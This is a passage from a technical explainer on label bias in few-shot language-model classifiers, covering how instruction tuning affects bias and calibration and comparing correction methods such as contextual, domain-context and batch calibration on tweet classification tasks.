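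The Llama-2 results may also overstate the benefit of instruction tuning. The tuned versions were trained on the Flan collection, roughly 20% of which comes from Super-NaturalInstructions, so their training data probably included some of the test tasks. Reif and Schwartz report no such overlap for Mistral, where tuning raised F1 by less than 0.01.

Tuned models were less sensitive to the choice of examples. In Mistral, the standard deviation of F1 across example sets fell from 0.092 in the base model to 0.059 in the tuned one. For each task, Reif and Schwartz also picked out the best and worst of the five sets after seeing the results. A user with only a handful of labelled texts can't tell in advance which set is best. With base Llama-2 7B, average F1 was 0.355 for the worst sets and 0.565 for the best, and average RSD was 1.083 and 0.384. The F1 gap was smaller for the tuned version, which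 averaged 0.494 with the worst sets and 0.636 with the best.

Reif and Schwartz varied the balance of eight examples on 197 two-class tasks and found that imbalance did less harm than Zhao and colleagues' work on GPT-3 would suggest. Splits of five to three and six to two made little difference on average, and label bias rose noticeably only when one class had one example or none. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the imbalance.

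Reif and Schwartz also looked at 18 tasks where the labels are interchangeable, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test. Label bias was usually lower on these tasks, as expected if the meanings of label names cause some of it. But tuned models given eight or more examples were often more biased on these tasks than on the full set. Replacing "hate" and "neutral" with letters therefore does not reliably remove label bias from a tuned model.

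### Why BiasScore rises while RSD falls

Reif and Schwartz attribute the difference to tuned models making more confident predictions on some classes than on others. This moves the models' average probabilities further from an even split, even as their answers become more accurate on most classes. Reif and Schwartz interpret this as a sign that subtler forms of bias persist after tuning.

A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. The first classifier below is the low-confidence one from before, tested on 100 hateful and 100 neutral tweets. The second gives the same answers but assigns each a probability of 0.98. The third also assigns 0.98 to each of its answers but is more accurate.

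| Classifier | Hateful tweets right | Neutral tweets right | Answers "hate" | RSD | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Same answers, near certain | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Better answers, near certain | 95% | 65% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Making the model more certain raises its BiasScore from 0.05 to 0.29 without changing any labels. Better answers then lower it to 0.14, still above where it started. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, its average probabilities are close to the share of answers each label gets, so BiasScore captures the full imbalance. If the model is unsure, BiasScore can miss most of that imbalance.

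A higher BiasScore after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model's preference for one label has grown. Reif and Schwartz's results with different example sets are consistent with this. For base Llama-2 7B, picking the set with the lowest BiasScore for each task gave an average F1 of 0.457, slightly below the overall average of 0.470. For the tuned version, the same method gave 0.614, compared with an overall average of 0.571. The pattern was the same for Mistral. Base Llama-2 13B was an exception, since its lowest-BiasScore sets were clearly better than average.

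### Overconfidence after instruction tuning

This explanation assumes that tuning makes models more certain than their accuracy justifies, and later studies of confidence calibration support that. They usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort a model's predictions into bands by confidence, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of predictions that were right:

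**ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|**

If a model makes all its predictions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is 0.20.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly, much as one reads the probabilities of label names in a few-shot classifier. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points.

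The size of the effect varied widely. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.080 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384 in Gemma 3 4B. Using a chat template, which marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant, raised ECE by another 2.7 points on average and accuracy by 1.1 points. A user who wants more moderate probabilities from a tuned model could therefore try a plain prompt, though accuracy would be slightly lower.

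Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models themselves for *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, so they knew exactly what had changed. They used supervised fine-tuning, the general method that OpenAI used for text-davinci-002. On exam questions in 42 languages, one version of Gemma 2 2B improved from 32.6% to 37.2% accuracy, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.051 to 0.317. The same tuning data raised the ECE of Mistral 7B only from 0.041 to 0.053, and Mistral's ECE fell on a second test with up to ten options per question. Overconfidence is therefore a common but not inevitable result of tuning.

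The training target probably causes much of it. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for putting all its probability on the word in the training answer. Label smoothing is a variant that reserves a share of the target, here 10%, and spreads it evenly over all the options. When Huang and colleagues tuned Gemma 2 2B on the same data with label smoothing, its ECE was 0.044 instead of 0.317, and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 37.0%.

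*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) offers a more theoretical explanation. Earlier work found that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of different inputs less diverse. A mathematical result sets an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data, and this limit rises as the features in those representations overlap more. A higher limit allows a larger error but does not prove that one occurs. The result also assumes that pairs of features follow a normal distribution, which may not hold in a language model.

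None of these studies measured text-davinci-002 or used tweets. Their results make it likely that a tuned classifier's label probabilities are too extreme, but by how much has to be checked for each model.

### Newer models

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) measured label bias in twelve newer open models, which were base and tuned pairs from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families. Their measure has the same form as BiasScore, but it uses the share of answers that each label receives instead of its average probability. The near-certain classifier with 80% "hate" answers and the hesitant one would both score 0.30, because confidence affects this measure only if it changes the answers.

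By this measure, the tuned versions usually spread their answers more evenly than the base versions, and larger models more evenly than smaller ones. Bhatt and Ivanova give full figures for Llama3.1 8B, with an instruction and two examples in each prompt:

| Task | Base: accuracy | Base: bias | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes or no | 74.2% | 0.203 | 78.8% | 0.159 |
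| Reading comprehension, yes or no (bAbI) | 59.0% | 0.410 | 86.6% | 0.131 |
| Everyday knowledge, yes or no (EWoK) | 65.9% | 0.305 | 75.0% | 0.122 |
| Does a statement follow? (SNLI) | 49.0% | 0.333 | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Science and maths exams, four options | 52.1% | 0.146 | 56.5% | 0.068 |

The instruction-tuned model was less biased than the base model on all ten datasets, with average bias falling from about 0.22 to 0.12. On bAbI, where half of the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", the base model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions. The tuned model gave its more common answer to 63%.

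Tuning reduced bias much less on SNLI, where the model had to choose between three digits that stood for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". The base model never answered "contradiction", and the tuned model's bias was nearly as large. The digits have no natural connection with their meanings, which may have made the task harder for both versions. All the datasets were balanced, and none involved detecting hate speech or irony, the tasks on which Fei and colleagues had found the largest domain-label bias.

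The gain in accuracy also appears in at least one detection task. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen detected illicit online promotion more accurately than their base versions when each prompt included 32 similar examples. Accuracy was compared using F1 scores, which don't show how much of the gain came from lower label bias.

### What tuned models take from label names and examples

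A classifier's answers depend less on its default preference when the text and the examples give it more evidence. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* tested how instruction tuning changes a model's use of that evidence. Some prompts reversed the labels in the examples. Others replaced the label names with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn the task only from the examples. Most prompts had 16 examples per class, many more than a typical few-shot prompt.

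The cleanest comparison is between Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. With meaningless labels, tuning raised the average accuracy of the smallest, 8-billion-parameter model by 9.6 points, so it had got better at learning from examples. But the base version was 23 points better at separating subjective from objective sentences.

With reversed labels, instruction tuning had the opposite effect. The researchers scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% when every example was reversed, but the Flan-PaLM models, which relied more on the labels' ordinary meanings, did not fall below chance.

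text-davinci-002 seems to contradict this. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the reversed labels most of the time. A model that reversed all its answers would have scored 9.7%. The original davinci only fell to about the level of guessing. Instruction tuning need not explain this difference, because code-davinci-002, the base model behind text-davinci-002, could also learn new label meanings from examples. The researchers left GPT-3 and its tuned relatives out of their comparison because tuning might not be the only difference between them.

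Smaller instruction-tuned models only partly follow examples with reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B an instruction and eight examples. Reversing the labels lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 47.4% on film reviews and from 66.8% to 53.7% on a hate-speech dataset, but did not teach it the opposite rule. Correctly labeled examples barely improved accuracy on hate speech, where the model scored 66.4% with the instruction alone.

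Two studies found similar resistance outside classification. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models were generally at least as likely as their tuned versions to accept a statement in the prompt that contradicted what they had learned, though Qwen3-8B was a notable exception. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that tuned models resist short, unsupported contradictions but still accept false claims in a coherent passage. Reversed labels are also short, unsupported contradictions, which may be why including only a few has so little effect.

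Meaningful label names help a tuned model more than a task instruction does. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* reports Flan-PaLM's accuracy with four examples per class on eleven tasks, including hate speech, where guessing would score 42.4% across the eleven.

| Prompt contains | Flan-PaLM 62B | Flan-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and meaningful labels | 74.3% | 82.2% |
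| Meaningful labels only | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Instruction only | 57.0% | 70.7% |
| Neither | 50.5% | 58.1% |

Removing the instruction lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 4.3 points, and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols lowered it by 17.3. This dependence on label names comes at least partly from the tuning data, where they nearly always had their normal meanings. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels raised the models' accuracy on reversed labels by 26 to 34 points, although on average they still did little better than guessing.

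These findings suggest that tuning may change label bias by helping the model use the meanings of "hate" and "neutral" better, so that a tweet's content influences the answer more and a default preference for one label decides fewer cases. But domain-label bias also comes from the meaning of label names. A model that relies more on the meaning of "hate" could react just as strongly to vocabulary typical of hateful tweets, and with greater confidence. Fei and colleagues measured domain-label bias only in base models, so they provide no direct evidence of how tuning affects it. They found, however, that correcting for the vocabulary of tweets still improved text-davinci-002, which suggests that tuning had not removed the bias.

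## Estimating the label prior and correcting for it

The correction for tweet vocabulary that improved text-davinci-002 is one of several calibration methods, all with two steps. The first step estimates the label prior, which is the average probability the model gives each label on inputs chosen to reveal its bias. The second removes this prior from the model's scores for real texts. The methods differ mainly in their inputs for the first step: one uses strings such as "N/A", another uses random words, and others use real texts.

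### Calibration as a moved cut-off

With two labels, the second step is simple. Let p be the probability of "hate" for a tweet, rescaled so that the two labels add up to one, and let q be the estimated prior of "hate". "Neutral" then has a probability of 1 − p and a prior of 1 − q. An uncalibrated classifier answers "hate" when p is above 0.5. Some calibration methods divide each probability by its prior and choose the label with the larger result, so the answer is "hate" when

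**p / q > (1 − p) / (1 − q)**

Multiplying both sides by q(1 − q) gives p − pq > q − pq, which simplifies to p > q. Other methods subtract the prior, so the answer is "hate" when

**p − q > (1 − p) − (1 − q)**

The right-hand side equals q − p, so this also simplifies to p > q. Either way, calibration replaces the cut-off of 0.5 with the estimated prior.

Suppose a model gives five tweets probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.70 for "hate", and only the first two are hateful. All five are above 0.5, so the uncalibrated classifier calls every tweet hateful and gets two right. Correcting for a prior between 0.90 and 0.93 would make all five classifications correct. But calibration cannot change the order of the tweets, so adding a neutral tweet at 0.95 would cause at least one error at any cut-off.

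*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes dividing by the prior as rotating the boundary between two classes and subtracting it as shifting the boundary. Both rules choose the same label when the two probabilities add up to one, because every text then lies on a single line and both boundaries cross it where a label's probability equals its prior. With raw probabilities, the rules can choose different labels. Suppose the model gives "hate" 0.30 and "neutral" 0.20, with the rest going to other words, and the raw priors are 0.06 and 0.03. Dividing gives 5 and 6.7, so "neutral" wins, but subtracting gives 0.24 and 0.17, so "hate" wins. If both pairs are first rescaled to add up to one, both rules choose "neutral".

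With three or more labels, the rules can disagree even after rescaling, as in this invented case:

| | hate | offensive | neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Estimated prior | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Probability divided by prior | 1.20 | 0.67 | **2.00** |
| Probability minus prior | **0.10** | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Dividing favours "neutral" because its probability is twice its prior, although the increase is only 0.05. Zhao and colleagues found that dividing worked better for classification, while subtracting worked better when the model could produce any of about 50,000 tokens. This is probably because most of those tokens have tiny priors, and dividing by a tiny number produces a huge score. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) implements their method but raises any prior below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value before dividing. This avoids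 division by zero but still greatly inflates the scores of very rare labels.

The divided scores no longer add up to one, so a user who wants probabilities has to rescale them. With a prior of 0.92 for "hate", the tweet at 0.97 gets scores of 1.05 for "hate" and 0.375 for "neutral". Dividing each by their sum gives "hate" a probability of 0.74. Reif and Schwartz instead apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score before rescaling, and this gives 0.66. Both methods give the same label, but a measure based on probabilities, such as BiasScore, will differ between them.

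### Priors from dummy inputs

Contextual calibration (CC), the method of Zhao and colleagues, needs no data beyond the prompt itself:

1. Keep the prompt, including any instruction and all the labelled examples, but replace the text to classify with "N/A". Make two more versions with "[MASK]" and with an empty string.
2. Read the label probabilities for each version and rescale them to add up to one.
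3. Average the three sets of probabilities to get the prior.
4. For each real text, divide the label probabilities by the prior and choose the label with the highest result.

With d standing for each dummy string in turn, the formulas are

**prior(y) = ⅓ × Σ P(y | d, C)**

**predicted label = the y in L with the highest P(y | x, C) / prior(y)**

Zhao and colleagues started from a standard correction that multiplies each label's score by a weight and adds a constant. Developers normally learn the weights and constants from labelled data. CC instead sets the constants to zero and chooses weights that make the labels score equally on the dummy inputs. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topic classes, CC's weights gave nearly the same accuracy as the best weights found with a labelled validation set.

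The choice of dummy string makes some difference to accuracy. In a one-shot test on SST-2 film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 74.2% with "N/A" alone and 79.0% with the three strings together. A string of random letters did just as well, at 79.3%, while "the" reached only 69.1%. Every string Zhao and colleagues tried improved on the uncalibrated scores. They chose the combination of three because it did best on AG News, so their AG News results may be slightly too high.

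In the five-tweet example, suppose "N/A" and the other strings give an average of 0.60 for "hate". The cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.60, but all five tweets are above that too, so the classifier still gets only two right. The estimate shifts the cut-off in the right direction but by much too little, because "N/A" contains none of the words in tweets that push the model towards "hate".

"N/A" can also have a bias of its own. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" made it favour "positive" slightly more on three collections of reviews, and repeating "N/A" to make a longer input increased this preference. Random English words did not have this effect. In tests across their datasets, replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's results. Using as many words as a typical text improved them further, and drawing the words from the task's own texts brought another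 large gain. Domain-context calibration (DC) combines these changes:

1. Collect unlabelled texts from the task, put all their words in one pool and note the average text length.
2. Draw that number of words at random from the pool to make a nonsense text. Repeat this until there are 20.
3. Put each nonsense text in the prompt as the text to classify, and average the 20 sets of label probabilities.
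4. Divide by this prior, as in CC.

**prior(y) = 1/20 × Σ P(y | random text, C)**

The nonsense texts keep the task's vocabulary but lose most of the meaning that depends on word order. If the classifier gives "hate" an average probability of 0.92 on these texts, the cut-off lies between the second and third tweets, and the classifier gets all five right.

Fei and colleagues built their random inputs from words in the whole unlabelled test set. In a check on four datasets, 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a good estimate, and 20 random inputs gave stable results. When they classified only the longest or shortest tenth of the texts, the random inputs had to be longer for the long texts and shorter for the short ones. A single prior may therefore fit poorly if a collection mixes one-line replies with long posts.

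### Priors from real inputs

Dummy inputs work less well when a task compares two texts. If a model has to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and both are "N/A", the two match exactly. Zhou and colleagues found that this pushed the model towards saying that one followed from the other. They suspect that random words can also form accidental connections with the examples in the prompt. Their method, batch calibration (BC), estimates the prior from the texts that the user wants to classify. It averages the model's label probabilities over a batch of M texts and subtracts the result:

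**prior(y) = 1/M × Σ P(y | xᵢ, C)**

**predicted label = the y in L with the highest P(y | x, C) − prior(y)**

The classifier has to score these texts anyway, so BC needs no extra calls to the model. The five tweets' average score for "hate" is 0.864. With that average as the cut-off, the classifier mislabels only the neutral tweet that scored 0.90.

The error arises because BC treats the average score as bias, although part of that average reflects how many tweets in the batch are really hateful. In a batch containing only the two hateful tweets, the mean would be 0.95, and BC would label the tweet scoring 0.93 neutral. With two labels, BC can never label every tweet in a batch hateful, since at least one must score at or below the average. BC therefore works best when the classes are about equally common in the batch.

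For texts that arrive over time, Zhou and colleagues keep a running average. After n batches, the next batch changes the prior to

**new prior = n/(n + 1) × old prior + 1/(n + 1) × mean of the new batch**

The same tweet may therefore get a different label early in the process than later. In tests on Google's PaLM 2-S, BC worked well with only about 10 unlabelled texts. An older method, which fits a separate cluster of scores to each class, needed more than 500 before its results stabilized. Ten texts can still be unrepresentative. If half of a large collection is hateful, about a third of random batches of 10 will contain at least seven texts from one class.

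**Correcting by more or less than the full prior.** Someone with a few labelled texts can adjust the strength of BC. Zhou and colleagues multiply the prior by a number γ before subtracting it, and choose the γ that works best on those texts. With two labels, the cut-off becomes 0.5 + γ(q − 0.5), so γ = 0 leaves the classifier unchanged and γ = 1 is ordinary BC. In the tweet example, γ = 1.15 would move the cut-off from 0.864 to 0.92 and correct the last error. Across 13 tasks, this raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%.

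Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, apply a weaker correction in a system where language models choose between fixed options. They divide by the running average raised to the power 0.75, an exponent chosen using labelled answers to other questions. They warn that even this lowers accuracy when the true mix of labels is extreme. For the five tweets, this correction gives a cut-off of 0.80, so the tweet at 0.82 also counts as hateful and only three answers are right. A partial correction does less damage when the estimated prior is too high, but it leaves more bias when the estimate is accurate or too low.

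**Averaging log-probabilities.** Some implementations of BC average logarithms of the probabilities. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write the two-label rule in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The classifier chooses the first label when a text's log-odds are above the batch average:

**log-odds(x) > mean log-odds of the batch**

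For the five tweets, the mean log-odds are 2.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.893. Using this as the threshold still gives four right answers, but a tweet at 0.88 would be "hate" under the first version of BC and "neutral" under this version.

The difference between the two averages grows when a model is nearly certain of some answers, as instruction-tuned models often are. Adding a sixth tweet with a probability of 0.9999 would raise the mean probability from 0.864 to 0.887, but it would raise the cut-off based on log-odds from 0.893 to 0.965, so the hateful tweet at 0.93 would then count as neutral. Anyone reporting results with BC should therefore state which average they used.

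**Using the prompt's own examples.** Reif and Schwartz suspected that CC and DC struggle with instruction-tuned models because such models rarely see placeholders or random words during tuning. They wanted natural inputs that required no additional texts, so they used the labelled examples already in the prompt. If an example stayed in the prompt, the model could simply copy its label. Leave-one-out calibration (LOOC) avoids this as follows:

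1. Remove one example from the prompt and keep the others in order.
2. Give the model the removed text to classify and record the label probabilities.
3. Repeat this for every example.
4. Average the results within each true class, then average the class averages to get the prior.
5. Divide by this prior, as in CC.

For K classes, the formula is

**prior(y) = 1/K × Σ over classes (mean P(y | xᵢ, C without example i) for examples of that class)**

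As with BiasScore, averaging by class stops an unbalanced set of examples from distorting the result. Suppose a prompt has three hateful examples and one neutral example. When each is left out of the prompt in turn, the hateful examples score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 for "hate" and the neutral one scores 0.86. The class averages are 0.96 and 0.86, so the prior is 0.91 and the classifier gets all five tweets right. With a simple average of the four scores, the prior would be 0.935 and the classifier would mislabel the hateful tweet that scores 0.93.

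LOOC needs enough examples to work. With one example per class, removing one leaves a prompt that shows only the other class, which is very different from the prompt the user wants to calibrate. Reif and Schwartz found that LOOC was often as good as the better of CC and DC with four examples, and clearly better than both with 8 or 16. The formula is also undefined for a class without an example, so it does not suit tasks with dozens of classes and a short prompt.

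**Using a labelled calibration set.** RBCorr, the method of Bhatt and Ivanova, requires more labelled data. The user scores a set of labelled texts with equal numbers from each class, averages the log-probability of each label and subtracts that average:

**score(y) = log P(y | x, C) − mean log P(y | xᵢ, C) over the balanced set**

Bhatt and Ivanova first add the probabilities of a label name with and without a space before it, because models treat these as different tokens. If a balanced calibration set had the same average log-odds in each class as the five tweets, 3.03 for hateful and 1.52 for neutral, the midpoint would be 2.28. This corresponds to a cut-off of 0.907, which classifies all five tweets correctly. BC in log-odds misclassified one only because the batch had more neutral tweets than hateful ones.

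They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions, drawing 100 sets of each size, and found that 100 questions usually gave stable results. That is a lot of labelling for a few-shot classifier, and someone with 100 labelled texts could also search directly for the best cut-off. The labels brought little benefit over BC in their comparison, where RBCorr's accuracy on the base version of Llama3.1 8B averaged only about half a point higher across ten datasets. However, all ten datasets were balanced, so the comparison did not test BC's main weakness. RBCorr should have a larger advantage when one class is rare.

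**Dummy inputs can give a poor estimate of the label prior.** Guo and Yuan compared CC, DC and BC on 45 cases in which a model gave the same answer to at least 80% of a balanced set of texts and its accuracy was close to chance. CC and DC each restored a reasonable balance of answers in 16 cases. BC did so in all 45, and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the answers remained inaccurate because the scores contained too little information about the texts.

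These tests favour BC because the texts were evenly split between the classes. They are also unusually hard because they use label names such as "circle" and "square" for ordinary texts, and three of the five models were diffusion models. But they help explain why CC fails. In the 38 most extreme cases, the dummy inputs always favoured the same label as the real texts, though often much less strongly. CC never worked when the log-odds of its prior were below 55% of the average log-odds on real texts. In the tweet example, the "N/A" prior of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, only 19% of the real-text average of 2.12.

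### Labels of several tokens

Scoring only the first token of each label name cannot separate "very positive" from "very negative". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* proposes a version of CC that scores whole names. For a name with n tokens, it takes the nth root of the name's probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

**normalised P(y | x, C) = P(y | x, C)^(1/n)**

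It calculates the same quantity for five dummy inputs: an empty string, a space, "N/A", "[MASK]" and "Lorem ipsum". The average of the five results is the prior, and the method divides each label's normalised probability by it. When label names are single tokens, taking the root changes nothing, so the method is the same as contextual calibration (CC) with two more dummy strings.

Taking the root is not enough without calibration, because the later tokens of a familiar phrase are easy to predict from the earlier ones. To demonstrate this, the researchers added an absurd sixth label to a five-class sentiment task, the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities*. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a glowing product review whose correct label was "very positive":

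| Label | Raw probability | Length-normalised | CC on whole names | Normalised, then calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.13 | 0.20 | almost 0 | **0.81** |
| positive | **0.86** | 0.39 | almost 0 | 0.14 |
| Dickens sentence | almost 0 | **0.41** | **0.99** | 0.04 |

The raw scores favour the shorter of the two positive labels. Length normalisation gives the Dickens sentence the highest score, because the model can predict most of its words. Applying contextual calibration to the whole label names is even worse, because a label that long has a tiny prior and dividing by it inflates the score.

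On eight datasets with five examples per prompt, the combined method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5. Applying the same normalisation to DC and BC gave 65.6 and 65.9. Most of the improvement came from datasets with many classes or long label names. The combined method lowered macro-F1 from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on a five-class set of film reviews. In both datasets, the five examples could cover every class, so there was less bias from unfamiliar label names to correct.

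### Data and cost

The table compares the methods using the same prompt for every text. The last two columns refer to the five-tweet example, with the invented priors used above and, for BC, mean probabilities.

| Method | Data needed besides the prompt | Extra model calls | Cut-off | Tweets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | none | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| CC | none | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| DC | about 50 unlabelled texts | 20 | 0.92 | 5 |
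| BC | a batch of the texts to classify | 0 | 0.864 | 4 |
| LOOC | none, but at least four examples in the prompt | one per example | 0.91 | 5 |
| RBCorr | about 100 labelled texts | one per labelled text | 0.907 | 5 |

For a user with thousands of tweets and one fixed prompt, even DC's 20 calls add almost nothing to the total. But if the prompt contains different examples for each text, such as the most similar ones from a labelled collection, each prompt has its own bias, so CC needs three more calls for every text and DC needs 20. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this can become prohibitively expensive. BC still needs no extra calls, but it averages over prompts that may have quite different biases.

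Reusing an old prior is risky. Bhatt and Ivanova applied RBCorr corrections estimated for one model, dataset or prompt format to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Only 10% of transfers between models or between prompt formats succeeded, and only 22% of transfers between datasets did.

All the methods also need the probability of every label name, which commercial services do not always provide. Fei and colleagues' published code for their GPT-3 experiments requests the 100 most probable next tokens, but *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* notes that commercial services now typically return no more than 20. Twenty is usually enough to include "hate" and "neutral", but a task with 50 classes may need an open model that the user can run directly.

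### Early gains on base models

CC made a large difference to the original GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues measured these accuracies for the 175-billion-parameter model with four examples in the prompt. The brackets give the standard deviation across five random sets of examples.

| Task | Uncalibrated | CC |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 61.0% (10.9) | 85.9% (1.3) |
| Question types (TREC) | 60.2% (7.6) | 69.7% (1.4) |
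| Does a statement follow? (CB) | 45.2% (19.4) | 60.7% (6.7) |
| Does a statement follow? (RTE) | 58.7% (11.9) | 60.4% (8.1) |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6% (3.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 84.6% (5.8) | 86.9% (4.0) |

The average gain was about nine points, but AG News alone accounts for nearly half of it. SST-2 had little room to improve. CC also made the results more consistent on all six tasks. With no examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reached 63.2% on AG News with CC, while the full GPT-3 reached 43.9% without it. Zhao and colleagues did not balance the labels of their examples, so their prompts probably had more majority label bias than balanced prompts would.

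The gains from CC were smaller on the wider range of tasks that Fei and colleagues tested. These are GPT-J's average macro-F1 scores with eight examples, calculated from their results for each dataset:

| Task type | Datasets | Uncalibrated | CC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic | 10 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Does a statement follow? | 4 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Detection, such as hate or irony | 10 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |
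| All | 24 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

DC raised the overall average by about ten points, a relative gain of roughly 20% over the uncalibrated score. CC raised it by one point but lowered the average on detection tasks. On the tweets about immigrants and women, CC raised macro-F1 from 32.8 to 36.4, and DC raised it to 61.2.

Fei and colleagues divided the datasets into three equal groups by domain-label bias. DC's advantage over both CC and the uncalibrated scores was generally larger in the groups with more bias, and in the most biased group only DC did significantly better than guessing. But vocabulary does not explain all of DC's gains. GPT-J also gained 11 points on the tasks about whether one statement follows from another, which had the least domain-label bias of the three task types. Some of that gain probably came from a better estimate of the bias caused by the prompt, since random text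 of normal length resembles a real input more closely than "N/A" does.

To limit costs, Fei and colleagues ran the full GPT-3 on only 12 of the 24 datasets. The model's average macro-F1 was 56.7 without calibration, 58.6 with CC and 64.3 with DC. DC's advantage over CC came mainly from the detection tasks and financial statements, while the two methods performed about equally well on film reviews and news topics. None of the prompts in these comparisons contained a task instruction.

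## The experiment on GPT-3 and text-davinci-002

Fei and colleagues first tested calibration on prompts without instructions, then compared prompts with and without a task instruction on both GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. DC raised both models' average scores with and without the instruction. The instruction made DC's gain larger on GPT-3 but much smaller on text-davinci-002, which scored highest with DC and no instruction.

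### Tweets and instructions

The test used three two-class tasks from TweetEval, a public collection of tweet classification tasks. The classifier had to detect hate speech against immigrants or women, irony, or offensive language. Every prompt contained eight labelled examples drawn at random from the training set, in this format:

```
Tweet: [text of the tweet]
Label: [hate or neutral]
```

The other two tasks used "ironic" and "offensive" in place of "hate". Fei and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and task with five random draws of examples and, to limit costs, classified at most 500 test tweets per task. With two models, two kinds of prompt and three tasks, this made 60 runs and up to 30,000 classifications.

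Each instruction was a single sentence. The one for hate speech begins "Classify tweets that are hateful against immigrants or women as hate" and assigns other tweets to "neutral". The others follow the same pattern. The irony instruction, for example, begins "Classify tweets that are ironic as ironic", which doesn't explain what irony is. Only the hate instruction adds information beyond the label names, by specifying which groups count. All three make "neutral" the default for tweets without the property in question.

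### The twelve scores

These are the average macro-F1 scores over the three tasks:

| Model | Task instruction | Uncalibrated | CC | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | no | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 | yes | 47.7 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | no | 58.5 | 57.3 | **71.9** |
| text-davinci-002 | yes | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced two-class task, so uncalibrated GPT-3 did no better than chance. In a related test, going from eight examples to sixteen without instructions raised GPT-3's DC score by only 1.3 points, while adding the instruction raised it by 6.8.

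text-davinci-002's lead over GPT-3 depended on the set-up. Without calibration, it led by 11.1 points when the prompt had no instruction and by 16.4 points when it had one. With both DC and an instruction, GPT-3 was half a point ahead. Much of text-davinci-002's apparent advantage on these tasks may therefore have come from lower label bias rather than a better ability to tell hateful tweets from harmless ones.

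### How the instruction changed the gain from calibration

To see whether instructions and calibration work together, one can compare the gain from calibration in the two kinds of prompt:

**interaction = gain from calibration with the instruction − gain without it**

The result is positive if the instruction makes calibration more useful and negative if it makes calibration less useful. The table gives the gains in macro-F1 points.

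| | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| CC's gain without instruction | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| CC's gain with instruction | +6.9 | −7.4 |
| **Interaction for CC** | **+4.5** | **−6.2** |
| DC's gain without instruction | +14.4 | +13.4 |
| DC's gain with instruction | +20.9 | +4.0 |
| **Interaction for DC** | **+6.5** | **−9.4** |

Without the instruction, DC helped the two models about equally. With it, DC helped GPT-3 five times as much as text-davinci-002.

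In the same figures, the instruction raised GPT-3's score by 0.3 points without calibration, 4.8 with CC and 6.8 with DC. On text-davinci-002, it raised the uncalibrated score by 5.6 points but lowered the CC score by 0.6 and the DC score by 3.8. The 9.4-point drop in DC's gain therefore combines a 5.6-point rise in the uncalibrated score with a 3.8-point fall in the DC score.

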